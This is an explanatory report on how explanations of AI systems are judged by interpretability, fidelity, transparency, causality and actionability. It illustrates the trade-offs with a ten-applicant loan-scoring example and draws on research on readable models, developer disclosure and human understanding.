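# Interpretability, fidelity, transparency, causality and actionability as competing criteria for explanations of AI

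## Explanations of AI systems and five ways to judge them

An explanation of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is information that helps a person understand why the system produced a particular output, or how it works in general. Lenders, hospitals and schools use AI systems in decisions about people, and the field of explainable AI (XAI) develops methods for explaining what those systems do. Researchers in the field disagree about what makes an explanation good. Some care most about whether people understand it (interpretability) or whether it matches what the system does (fidelity). Others care most about whether the system and its makers are open (transparency), whether the explanation identifies what causes the outcome (causality), or whether someone can use it (actionability). An explanation can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another.

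In ordinary software a programmer writes the rules, but in machine learning a training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that turn an input into an output, until the outputs fit a collection of past cases. This makes large models hard to explain, because nobody picks the individual parameters and there are millions of them or more, with effects that depend on one another. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, calls a model a black box when people cannot comprehend it, either because they have no access to its internals or because the internals are too complex to follow. A March 2025 draft of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability*, a specification from two international standards bodies, uses a separate term for each condition. Outsiders can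 obtain only the outputs of a "closed box", while an "opaque box" has a structure that people cannot read. A company can open a closed box by publishing the model, but publishing an opaque one does not make its structure readable.

### A small loan model

A model simple enough to work by hand makes it possible to check any explanation against the truth. A lender scores each applicant as follows:

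score = income points + savings points + 3 if the application came from a recent-model phone

The lender approves every application that scores 10 or more. Ten people apply.

| Applicant | Income | Savings | Recent phone | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | no | 7 | refused |
| B | 7 | 4 | no | 11 | approved |
| C | 6 | 4 | no | 10 | approved |
| D | 5 | 3 | yes | 11 | approved |
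| E | 3 | 2 | yes | 8 | refused |
| F | 8 | 5 | yes | 16 | approved |
| G | 2 | 2 | no | 4 | refused |
| H | 7 | 2 | no | 9 | refused |
| J | 5 | 4 | no | 9 | refused |
| K | 6 | 3 | yes | 12 | approved |

The phone decides two of these cases. Without it D would score 8 and K would score 9, and the lender would refuse both.

Actual repayment works differently from the model. It depends only on income and savings, and each extra point of income raises savings by half a point. People with more money tend to own newer phones, so owners of newer phones repay more often on average, but giving someone a newer phone would not make that person more likely to repay.

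The phone bonus has a real counterpart. Berg, Burg and colleagues (2018), in *On the Rise of FinTechs*, studied more than 250,000 purchases from a German online furniture shop that ships goods before collecting payment. Customers on Apple's iOS defaulted less than customers on Android, and the difference was as large as that between customers with a median credit score and those at the 80th percentile. Ten digital traces, including the device, the email provider and the time of day, predicted default slightly better than the credit bureau's score. Given one customer who paid and one who defaulted, the traces ranked the pair correctly 69.6% of the time, compared with 68.3% for the bureau's score. Berg and colleagues interpret the device as a proxy for income, which is harder to collect. Their data are observational, so they support using the phone to predict default but provide little evidence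 about what would happen if a customer switched phones.

### What to explain, to whom and for what purpose

Applicant A, refused with a score of 7, might ask the lender, "Why did you refuse me?" That question is about one output, so the answer is a local explanation. "How do you score people?" is about the whole model and calls for a global explanation. A might also ask who built the system, what data they used, and who checked it. Studying the formula would not answer these questions.

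The global explanation of the loan model takes one line. Mittelstadt notes that people can grasp a whole model this way only if it is fairly simple, with few features and few interactions between them. For larger models, a local explanation is often the only kind short enough to read, but readers may apply it to cases it does not cover.

The right explanation also depends on who is asking for it. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the examples of a system builder, who may want help with debugging, and a regulator, who wants to know whether the system meets the rules. An account of every factor could suit the builder but be useless to the regulator.

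Two careful readers can need different explanations because their purposes differ. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compares a loan applicant with a scientist studying a model of protein interactions. The applicant needs a short list with no false entries, because acting on a false entry wastes effort. The scientist can use expert knowledge to rule out false entries and would rather read a long list than miss a discovery.

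### Kinds of explanation

A readable model, such as a points score or a short decision tree, needs no separate explanation because people can follow it from input to output. For other models, researchers rely on post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after training.

One such method builds a surrogate model, a simpler model that imitates the complex one. The rule "approve anyone with at least 5 income points" is a crude surrogate for the lender's formula. It reproduces eight of the ten decisions and gets H and J wrong. A surrogate can also imitate the complex model only on inputs close to one case. LIME, a popular tool, does this by querying the complex model on such inputs and fitting a simple model to the outputs.

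A feature attribution gives each input a number for its influence on one output, measured against a baseline. The average score among the ten applicants is 9.7, and A scores 2.7 points lower. Income accounts for 1.3 points of that gap, savings for 0.2 and the phone for 1.2. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, takes its general formula from game theory and treats the inputs as players who divide the output among themselves. When the score is a simple sum of points and the baseline is the average applicant, SHAP reduces to subtracting the average points for each input from A's points for that input.

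A counterfactual explanation states a change to the input that would have changed the output. If A had applied from a recent-model phone, the score would have been 10 and the lender would have approved the loan. Three more savings points would have had the same effect. Most refusals have several counterfactuals, so somebody has to choose which one the applicant sees.

Language models introduced explanations written in ordinary prose. A chain of thought is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its answer. Other methods describe a model's activations in words. An activation is the list of numbers that a neural network computes at one of its layers while processing an input. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes natural language autoencoders, which use two copies of the model. One copy turns an activation into a description, the other turns the description back into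 an activation, and training rewards a close match between the original and the reconstruction. *Activation Oracles* (2025) instead trains a model to answer questions about another model's activations.

### The five criteria

Each criterion puts a different question to whatever the lender tells A.

| Criterion | Definition | Question about A's refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | The degree to which a given person can understand an explanation or a model, shown by what that person can then predict or answer | Having read the explanation, could A predict the lender's decision on H? |
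| Fidelity | The degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually does | Do the stated reasons match the sum that gave A a 7? |
| Transparency | Openness to inspection, either of the model's workings or of how people built, tested and governed it | Can A, or an auditor, examine the formula and the records behind it? |
| Causality | The property of naming what produces an outcome, so that changing the named thing would change the outcome | Would a change in the stated reason have changed A's outcome? |
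| Actionability | The degree to which an explanation lets a particular person take a step that serves a goal beyond understanding | Does A now have a step to take towards a loan? |

Lenders in the United States who refuse credit must send the applicant a notice of the principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) uses these notices as its case study. Suppose A's notice lists low income and low savings. A will understand these reasons and probably believe them, but could not work out from them why the lender approves D and refuses J, who has the same income as D and more savings. The notice also leaves out the phone, which accounts for 3 points, exactly the number by which A falls short of approval. The notice therefore has only partial fidelity. It does have plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation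 seems to a reader, whether or not it matches the model.

The ISO/IEC draft makes a related distinction between a *rationale*, which identifies causes that affected the system's decision, and a *justification*, which gives sufficient grounds for the decision but leaves open whether the system used them. The lender could justify F's approval by income and savings alone, because they total 13 points, but the model also added 3 points for the phone.

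A different notice might state that the same application would have succeeded if A had sent it from a recent-model phone. This is true of the model, and A can easily act on it by borrowing a phone and applying again. The phone is a cause of the lender's decision but not of repayment, because a newer phone doesn't make A any more likely to repay. Borrowing one is a form of recourse, the usual word for a way of turning a refusal into an approval, but whether it is good recourse is disputed.

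The lender could also publish the formula. That would serve A well by nearly every standard in the table, but only because the formula fits on one line. If the lender published a model with a million parameters, an auditor could test it, but A would understand no more than before.

### How usage varies

Writers on the subject do not share a vocabulary. The published ISO/IEC specification notes "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field, and Subhash and colleagues found that the same property may be called robustness in one paper, stability in another and fidelity in a third. Two people who disagree about whether a model is interpretable may therefore disagree only about what the word means.

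Phillips and colleagues, writing for NIST, set out four principles. *Explanation* requires a system to supply evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes, which need not be correct or intelligible. *Meaningful* requires that the intended recipients understand them. *Explanation Accuracy* requires that they correctly reflect how the system reached its output, whether or not the output was right. An accurate explanation of D's approval therefore has to mention the phone, even if the phone is a poor reason to approve a loan. *Knowledge Limits* requires a system to operate only in the conditions its designers intended and only when its confidence is high enough. *Meaningful* corresponds closely to interpretability as the table defines it, and *Explanation Accuracy* to fidelity. *Knowledge Limits* concerns when a system should decline to answer, which none of the five criteria covers. NIST's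 list has no separate principle for causality or actionability.

Mittelstadt uses "interpretability" for how a system functions and how it produced a given output, and "transparency" for how people designed, tested and govern it. Under these definitions, a lender who publishes its scoring formula contributes to interpretability. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), by contrast, counts a model as transparent when its developer discloses the architecture and parameters. Mittelstadt also separates an explanation's causal validity, meaning its truth and completeness, from its meaningfulness to an audience. NIST similarly distinguishes accurate explanations from meaningful ones, but Mittelstadt ties accuracy to causes.

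Actionability has the least settled meaning of the five. Vilone and Longo (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a review of about 350 articles, define it as an algorithm's capacity to transfer new knowledge to its users. *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) treats it as one dimension of interpretability. Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, define it as the ability to support practical action, but they count a change of belief as an action. When asked what further information would lead to, one doctor they interviewed said it would mean trusting the application more.

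The rest of this report uses the definitions in the table. Interpretability is relative to a person, so the same model can be interpretable to the lender's engineer and not to A. Fidelity and faithfulness mean the same thing, as they do for Shanklin and colleagues. Transparency covers two things that Mittelstadt keeps apart: *model transparency*, which is access to the model's workings, and *disclosure*, which is information about how people built, tested and governed the system. A causal explanation may describe causes inside the model, where the phone is a cause, or in the world, where it is not. An actionable explanation must support a step toward some goal beyond trust or understanding, such as getting the loan. "Explainability" has no fixed meaning in relation to these five criteria. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) requires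 both interpretability and fidelity for it, while other writers use it as a synonym for interpretability.

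## The case for transparent models and open developers

The basic argument for transparency is that an applicant who cannot inspect a lender's model cannot check the reasons the lender gives. The argument covers both the model and the organisation behind it. With access to the formula, applicant A could recompute the score of 7. Disclosure by the lender would also show where the 3 points for a recent phone came from, which past loans the lender studied before setting them, and who approved them. A lender could publish the formula without this history, or publish a long account of its testing and governance while keeping the formula secret.

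### What inspection can show

Access to a model helps only people who can understand it. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes three levels at which a person might understand how a model works.

- **Simulatability.** A person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. The loan formula passes easily, because scoring an applicant takes two additions.
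- **Decomposability.** Each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. A points score with 500 familiar inputs could pass this test even though nobody could hold it all in mind. The loan formula would fail if the lender replaced income with an anonymous statistic, however short the formula remained.
- **Algorithmic transparency.** People understand the training procedure. For a linear model they can prove that training will settle on a single solution, even with data nobody has seen yet. Modern deep learning offers no such guarantee.

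Even a decomposable model can mislead. In Lipton's example of a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Someone who reads that weight on its own would understand it but could still draw the wrong conclusion.

The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the levels as nested, so any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. The loan formula suggests that this may not always hold, because a person can follow every step of the sum without knowing whether a statistical procedure or a manager's hunch produced the 3 points.

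No type of model is guaranteed to be readable. A balanced decision tree that asks 13 yes-or-no questions on every route has more than 16,000 nodes. A reader can follow one applicant's route through it but can't take in the whole tree. Lipton argues that a deep tree or an unwieldy rule list may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, also use trees of different sizes to distinguish transparency from understanding. A reader can inspect any tree, but understanding it depends on its size and on what the reader already knows.

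Disclosure covers more than the logic of a decision. Mittelstadt cites six kinds of explanation distinguished by the UK Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute, and only one, the rationale, concerns that logic. The others cover responsibility for the system, the data, fairness, safety and performance, and social impact. Disclosure depends on keeping records. If the lender saves neither A's application nor the version of the formula it used that day, nobody can reconstruct the refusal later.

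### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that where a wrong decision could do serious harm, it is a mistake to accept an unreadable model and explain it with a surrogate, as many researchers do. If the surrogate matched the model on every input, people could use it instead, so if the model is still needed, the surrogate must be wrong somewhere. A surrogate that agrees with the model 90% of the time gives a wrong account in one case out of ten, and the person reading it usually cannot tell whether theirs is that case.

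The loan model shows how hard such errors are to notice. Suppose the formula were secret and a consultant said that the lender approves applicants with at least 6 income points and 3 savings points, as well as owners of recent phones with at least 5 income points. This account reproduces all ten decisions but fails on a new case. If A asks whether a recent phone would have helped, the consultant's rule predicts a refusal, because A has only 4 income points. Under the real formula, A would score 10 with the phone and get the loan.

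A surrogate can also reproduce a model's outputs using different features. COMPAS is a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race affected that model's predictions, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so race could affect the predictions of ProPublica's model even if COMPAS never uses it. COMPAS may still treat groups unequally, but ProPublica could not establish from the linear model how COMPAS computes its scores.

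Other explanations leave out too much. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that influenced a classifier, but it doesn't show how the classifier used them. Rudin shows two almost identical maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute".

Complexity also causes practical problems. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries per person. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, and the errors are independent, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

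The claim that explanations must be wrong applies to surrogates, but not to every statement about a model. "With three more savings points, A would have got the loan" is exactly true, even though it could not replace the formula. Rudin objects to such statements for other reasons, mainly that the easiest change differs from person to person and the lender rarely knows which change is easiest for a given applicant.

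Cynthia Rudin proposes restricting a model's form from the beginning, so that its explanation and its computation are the same thing. The right restriction depends on the field, and might be a few rules or a short points score. She also suggests two policies. The stronger would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. The weaker would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

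### Does a readable model cost accuracy?

Both policies assume that accurate readable models often exist, which many researchers doubt. Rudin calls the general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, particularly for tabular data, where each row is a case and each column has a clear meaning, such as income or age. Her technical argument concerns the *Rashomon set*, which contains every model whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best. Many models often fit a finite dataset about equally well. If the Rashomon set is large and its models make varied predictions, a simple function could probably approximate some of them, so the set probably includes simple models too.

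The lender's formula and the consultant's rule are a small example, because both fit the same ten decisions. That is a serious problem for a surrogate, which has to match one particular model everywhere. A replacement only has to predict repayment as well as the old model did, and it can disagree with that model in individual cases. The Rashomon argument gives a reason to expect simple, accurate models, but it does not prove that one exists for any given data set, so somebody has to look for it.

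Looking can be hard work for a computer. CORELS, a program that Rudin and others developed, searches for the list of if-then rules that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. With λ at 0.01, a rule earns its place only by removing at least one percentage point of error. On criminal records from Broward County, Florida, the program found its best list in under a minute. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. These three rules had true and false positive rates similar to those of COMPAS with its 130-odd factors, and similar negative rates.

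The comparison between the three rules and COMPAS does not test readable models against complex learned ones, because COMPAS is probably simple too. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin notes that its documentation suggests people could read it if the company released it. The result is still a good argument against paying for a secret model. A credit-scoring contest in 2018 came closer to such a test. The organisers told entrants to build a black box that predicts default and then explain it. One team submitted a readable additive model instead and won a prize, and Rudin reports no difference in performance between black boxes and readable models on that data.

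Readable models can also become more accurate because people find mistakes by reading them. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, Rudin found at most a 1% difference between algorithms on a fixed data set. Correcting the data after studying the results brought larger gains.

Recent tests on tabular data mostly support her, with exceptions. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven data sets using macro F1, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1 that gives each class equal weight. On one data set, XGBoost, a strong black-box method built from many trees, scores 0.716 and logistic regression scores 0.701. On another, XGBoost scores 0.974 and logistic regression only 0.358, but a single decision tree reaches 0.932. A researcher who tried only logistic regression on that data set would have concluded that the task needed a black box. XNNTab itself, a neural network that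 its designers class as fully interpretable, scores within 0.02 of XGBoost on six of the data sets and 0.064 below it on the seventh.

There is no single readable method to recommend, either. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 real data sets. The best predictions of quantities usually came from explainable boosting machines, which add up a learned contribution from each input, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula. The methods had no stable ranking for sorting cases into two classes, and the properties of a data set gave little help in choosing among them. Methods that aim for very small models also took much longer to train. The study left out black boxes, so it cannot show how readable methods perform against them. It also judged readability by a model's structure and did not test whether people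 make better decisions with a readable model.

Studies in particular fields have found similar results. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks in which opaque models were more accurate than readable ones, but by a limited margin. It also describes a study of public-policy settings that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and readability.

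The newest designs make it harder to say whether a model is readable. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) starts from a large pretrained network that predicts new rows of a table from labelled examples. For each new case, the network picks out similar past cases. The program then adjusts a general linear rule to fit them, and the adjusted rule makes the prediction. Over 386 evaluations, this method trailed the leading network by 1.1 percentage points and beat CatBoost, a popular tree-based method, in 266. The last step is simulatable, since an applicant could check the arithmetic of such a score line by line. The earlier steps are not, because an unreadable network chose the comparison cases and supplied the targets for the fit, and the rule's weights do not show how the applicant's details affected that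 choice.

Rudin accepts that the choice of algorithm matters for images and speech, where the raw inputs are pixels or sound rather than tables. But she points to image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with learned examples, such as the head of a particular sparrow, and perform about as well as the networks they came from. *Transparent AI* (2025) likewise predicts a larger performance gap between readable and opaque models where data have many dimensions or subtle patterns. No model that a person could follow step by step comes close to language models at writing software or answering open-ended questions, so a readable model can't replace them for those tasks, but people can still demand openness from the developer.

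### What developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures that openness by scoring the companies that build large general-purpose models on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover the resources behind a model, such as data, labour and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and the company's policies. Two researchers independently score every indicator, and each company can then contest its result.

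*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of the index, scored 13 companies. The average was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their inputs, averaging 9.2 points out of 34. Eight revealed nothing about the size, language or subject mix of their training data. Twelve published results on their models' capabilities, but only two released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat the tests. None disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data, so a reader cannot tell how much of a high test score comes from memorized answers.

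The average was 58 in 2024, and it fell by about a third partly because the researchers replaced 55 of the indicators, made others stricter and scored a different group of companies. Seven companies prepared their own reports, down from 14, and the researchers compiled the other six from public information. Some of the decline does reflect reduced disclosure. In 2024 AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, but it did not do so in 2025, although it remained one of the three highest scorers.

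Wan and colleagues attribute part of the secrecy to copyright lawsuits, which make it risky to describe training data, and to competition over computing power. Disclosure is still possible under these pressures, since IBM earned all 34 points for inputs. But IBM sells mainly to businesses, which have reasons to ask where a model's data came from. The developers of the models that probably took the most computing power to train also reveal the least about it.

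A high score means that a company has been forthcoming, which may or may not help a given reader. A company that does not know how much energy its cloud provider used can earn the point by saying so and naming the provider. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, ask what companies should publish, for whom, and for which decisions. Their example is Anthropic's reports on misuse of its models, which governments, security teams and other developers can use to detect similar threats. Someone in A's position would get little from these reports. A better index would also not settle whether people understand the models any better. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that the standardised data needed to track explainability over time do not exist.

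### Published weights and secret reasons

Publishing a model's weights (its parameters) is the most visible form of openness, but it counts for only one of the index's 100 indicators. Wan and colleagues found that five of the 13 companies publish the weights of their main model. Two of these, IBM and AI21 Labs, averaged 81 points, while the other three, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30, below the average for all companies. The company Writer, which keeps its weights private, scored 72.

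If the lender replaced its formula with a neural network of a million parameters and published the weights, anyone could inspect the model, but A would learn nothing from it because the network fails all three of Lipton's tests. An auditor could still run thousands of applications through it twice, once with a recent phone and once without, and count how many decisions change. That experiment could expose the phone bonus but would not show which past loans produced it, because the weights come without the training data.

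The opposite failure occurs when the lender uses the original formula but keeps it secret. The lender tells A, "You would have got the loan with three more savings points." This is true, and A fully understands it and can predict what would follow from it. But A has to take the lender's word for it, because an invented reason would have sounded just as clear. A also cannot discover that a recent phone was worth the same three points, or that D got a loan because of one.

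According to Rudin, the COMPAS score does not account for the seriousness of the current crime, so judges must do that themselves. She suspects that many do not know this. If the formula were published, anyone reading it could immediately see the omission.

Companies argue that secrecy protects trade secrets and guards against gaming, in which people raise their scores without changing what the score should measure. Rudin answers that a well-designed score cannot be gamed, because raising it would require improving what it measures. In the loan example, she is right about income and savings, and only the phone bonus can be gamed. She adds that secrecy encourages complexity, since outsiders could work out a very simple formula from its outputs.

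Lipton notes that FICO, whose credit scores many American lenders use, chose logistic regression partly because people can interpret it. Borrowers can improve their debt ratio, one of the model's inputs, by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount, but this doesn't make them more able to repay. A lender could drop every input that applicants can manipulate like this, but some of those inputs help predict default, as the device data from the German furniture shop did. Publishing the formula may therefore lead to a somewhat less accurate model, even when the model is perfectly readable.

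## The case for explanations people can understand

Researchers who put interpretability first argue that people ask for explanations to understand something, so an explanation that its audience cannot follow has failed, even if it is entirely true. For example, publishing the scoring formula would explain nothing to applicant A if A could not add three numbers. Sokol and Flach define explainability as requiring particular people to understand the system, not just receive information about it.

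*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to present something to people in terms they can understand. Which terms those are depends on the person and the task. A doctor at a bedside has to take in an explanation quickly, while a scientist may have days to study one. Experts also group facts that a novice has to handle one at a time, so they may prefer a larger model over a smaller, more opaque one if the larger model confirms what they know.

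Doshi-Velez and Kim think only some systems need explaining. A machine that sorts mail by postal code does not, because the problem is well studied and mistakes do little harm. A system needs explaining when people cannot write down in advance everything they want from it. A lender may want a fair model without being able to list every form of unfairness, and an explanation its staff can follow gives them a chance to notice the phone bonus and object to it.

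### Three kinds of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim complain that researchers often judge interpretability on the principle that "you'll know it when you see it". They describe three ways to collect evidence instead.

The most direct method is application-grounded evaluation, in which real users do the real task. A lender could give explanations to its loan officers and count how many mistaken refusals they catch. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing this result with how many the officers catch when another person explains the decisions. Human-grounded evaluation also tests people, but on a simpler task. Volunteers with no experience of lending might read an explanation of A's refusal and then predict the decision on H. This is cheaper, and it suits general questions, such as which explanations people follow best under time pressure.

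In functionally-grounded evaluation, researchers calculate a formal stand-in for understandability, such as the number of rules in a list, without involving people. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate after experiments with people have validated the type of model in question. Without such experiments, the stand-in may measure something other than understandability. Subhash and colleagues define the compactness of an explanation by the mental effort it takes to understand, but found that the formulas in the literature in effect measure size. By such a measure, the lender's formula would be equally compact if it were written in a language that A cannot read.

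Few researchers test explanations on people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers with keywords related to explainability. Only 128 of them, or 0.7%, reported a human study. A keyword search also picks up papers that make no claim about human understanding, so the share is probably higher among papers that do.

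### How people explain things to one another

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller argues that AI researchers mostly rely on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, and that the experts who know a model best are badly placed to judge what will help a lay user.

One of Miller's main findings is that explanations are contrastive. People want to know why one thing (which Miller calls the fact) happened instead of another (the foil), though they often leave the foil unspoken. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but not if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because the heat would explain either action.

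When A asks, "Why did you refuse me?", the right answer also depends on the foil.

| What A has in mind | What makes the difference |
|---|---|
| Why me, when you approved D? | The phone. Both have 3 savings points, and D's extra income point would only have brought A to 8. |
| Why me, when you approved C? | Income and savings. Neither has a recent phone, and C has two more income points and one more savings point. |

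Miller points out that a contrastive question can be easier to answer than a request for a full explanation, since the explainer needs only the difference between the two cases. But it is hard for a machine to work out which foil the person has in mind. Some philosophers doubt that every explanation is contrastive. Miller cites Van Bouwel and Weber, who hold that people sometimes ask plain questions out of curiosity and want to know how something came about without comparing it with anything.

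People also rarely expect a complete list of causes, and they settle for one or two. Mittelstadt reports a common recommendation that AI explanations should mention any abnormal input that influenced the result. In A's case this would favour income, which is 4 points against an average of 5.3. A's savings are close to average, and six of the ten applicants have no recent phone, so neither stands out. But the lack of a recent phone accounts for almost as much of A's shortfall from the average score as income does. An officer who chose the most natural-sounding cause would leave out the phone, which is the part of the formula A is least likely to guess.

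Miller adds that people find statistics unsatisfying without a causal explanation. For example, A could learn that the lender refused all three applicants with fewer than 5 income points and still want to know why.

Finally, explaining is a social activity, usually a conversation. The explainer guesses what the listener already knows, and the listener asks about what is still unclear. In Miller's invented example, a program labels a picture as a spider and not a beetle because the animal has eight legs. The user asks how the program knows that spiders have eight legs, then why it did not consider an octopus, and learns that it can only classify arthropods. If told that low income was the reason, A could likewise ask why D got a loan with only one more point of income. To answer honestly, the officer would have to mention the phone.

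Conversation does not always clear up a misunderstanding, however. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about explanations of an AI system that scored requests for a higher credit card limit. The participants generally read the displayed information correctly, but when they wanted something the explanation did not contain, they often made up an answer without realising it. A could easily do the same with the feature attribution for the refusal, which assigns savings only 0.2 points of the shortfall, and conclude that savings hardly matter to the lender. But a savings point counts exactly as much as an income point, and the figure is small only because A's savings are near the average.

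Giving participants more explanations, through a dashboard or an ordinary chatbot, did not reliably correct such mistakes. Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that tells users what the current explanation cannot establish before offering one that can answer their question. In an online study with 316 people, this chatbot significantly improved participants' ability to recognise unsupported conclusions.

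### Correct explanations and good ones

If people want only one or two causes, a satisfying explanation will usually be incomplete. Mittelstadt describes this problem using the philosopher Peter Achinstein's distinction between a correct explanation, which gives the real causes, and a good one, which also suits the needs, interests and expertise of the person who asked. If a network with a million parameters had refused A, a full record of its arithmetic would be a correct explanation but a bad one.

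Philosophers disagree about how fundamental this distinction is. On the traditional view, an event has a full explanation regardless of who is asking, and choosing which parts to tell a given listener is a separate, practical matter. Pragmatists such as Hilary Putnam and Bas van Fraassen hold that the context is part of the explanation. Van Fraassen describes explanation as a relation between a theory, a fact and a context, whereas traditionalists include only the theory and the fact. If he is right, there is no single best explanation of A's refusal, and the best one for A may differ from the best one for an auditor.

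The disagreement has little effect on how to judge an explanation of a loan decision, because both sides accept that being true and communicating well are different things. The pragmatists, as Mittelstadt presents them, expect a good explanation to be correct and to suit its audience, so their view does not justify telling someone something false because it is easier to follow.

### Measuring understanding

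Researchers have two main ways to test whether someone has understood a model. In forward simulation, as in the example with H, a person reads an explanation and predicts the model's output on an input. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, its output and an explanation, and predicts how the output would change if the input changed. For example, A might have to say whether having a recent phone would have led to approval. Doshi-Velez and Kim originally proposed a harder version of counterfactual simulation, in which people say what would have to change in the input to produce a desired output.

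A badly designed test can give away the answer. LIME, for example, displays the model's predicted probability, so people can predict the output for the case it explains without understanding the model. Hase and Bansal avoided this in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) by testing people on cases they had not seen explained. They also measured how well people predicted the model's outputs before seeing any explanations. The model got half of the test cases wrong, so nobody could do well by working out the true answer and assuming the model was right.

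One study tested five kinds of explanation on 32 undergraduates, using models that classified film reviews and predicted people's incomes. Only two kinds clearly helped. LIME improved participants' predictions of the income model's output by about 11 percentage points, and explanations that showed a similar past case improved their counterfactual predictions by about 10. The small sample left wide margins of error, so some of the other methods may have helped too.

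An easier method, which researchers still use, is to ask people whether an explanation is clear. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that people rated their understanding of explanatory charts at 3.96 out of 5 when a language model explained the charts, and at 3.61 when it did not. Ratings are the weakest of these measures because they record how well people think they understand, which people tend to overestimate.

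Psychologists call this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the original experiments by Rozenblit and Keil, who asked people how well they understood everyday objects such as zips and can openers. People rated their understanding lower after trying to write out, step by step, how the objects worked. People were more overconfident about mechanisms than about facts, stories or procedures.

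Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in a loan setting. They showed 107 online participants a model's predictions of which borrowers would default, first without explanations and then with SHAP attributions. The participants' average rating of their own understanding rose from 4.33 to 4.75 out of 7. They then answered eight questions about what the model would predict and got 2.66 right on average, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. Taking the test barely affected their confidence, but seeing the results lowered the average rating to 3.64, below where it was before they saw any explanations.

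Other experiments have found that people's ratings of an explanation are a poor guide to whether they understood it. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people who rated an explanation higher were better at predicting the model's behavior. Their combination of four methods received some of the highest ratings but did not clearly improve people's predictions. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, also describes a case in which readable models improved people's measured understanding without significantly changing how highly they rated their own understanding.

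### Pleasing stories

Critics object that rewarding explanations for being easy to follow encourages plausible accounts that have little fidelity to the model. People may accept them anyway, and *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) warns that such accounts can leave users with false beliefs about a system and unwarranted trust in it. Miller acknowledges that if the aim is to win a user's trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes serve better than the true cause.

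An explanation can mislead without stating anything false. Mittelstadt gives the example of a law school that could explain an admission decision by ethnicity, exam results or grades, and could choose whichever factor drew the least criticism. Misleading people may be a particular risk with the easiest explanations. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) found that people considered an explanation easiest to understand when they understood what it stated but misjudged what it left unspecified.

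Defenders of interpretability can reply that these are failures of understanding, and that a proper test would expose them. Suppose the lender tells A, "You need 10 points of income and savings combined." This explanation is clear and sounds fair, and A might ask nothing further. But if A uses it to predict the other decisions, A will be wrong about D and K, who got their loans because of their phones. The test has to include cases like these, because the lender's explanation gives the right answer for all six applicants without recent phones.

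Researchers apply the same idea to language models. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a second model tries to predict how the first will answer a related question, with and without the first model's explanation of an earlier answer. The explanations improved the predictions for every model tested. Because a model made the predictions, the result does not show that people could use the explanations. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) runs a similar test with people as well as models.

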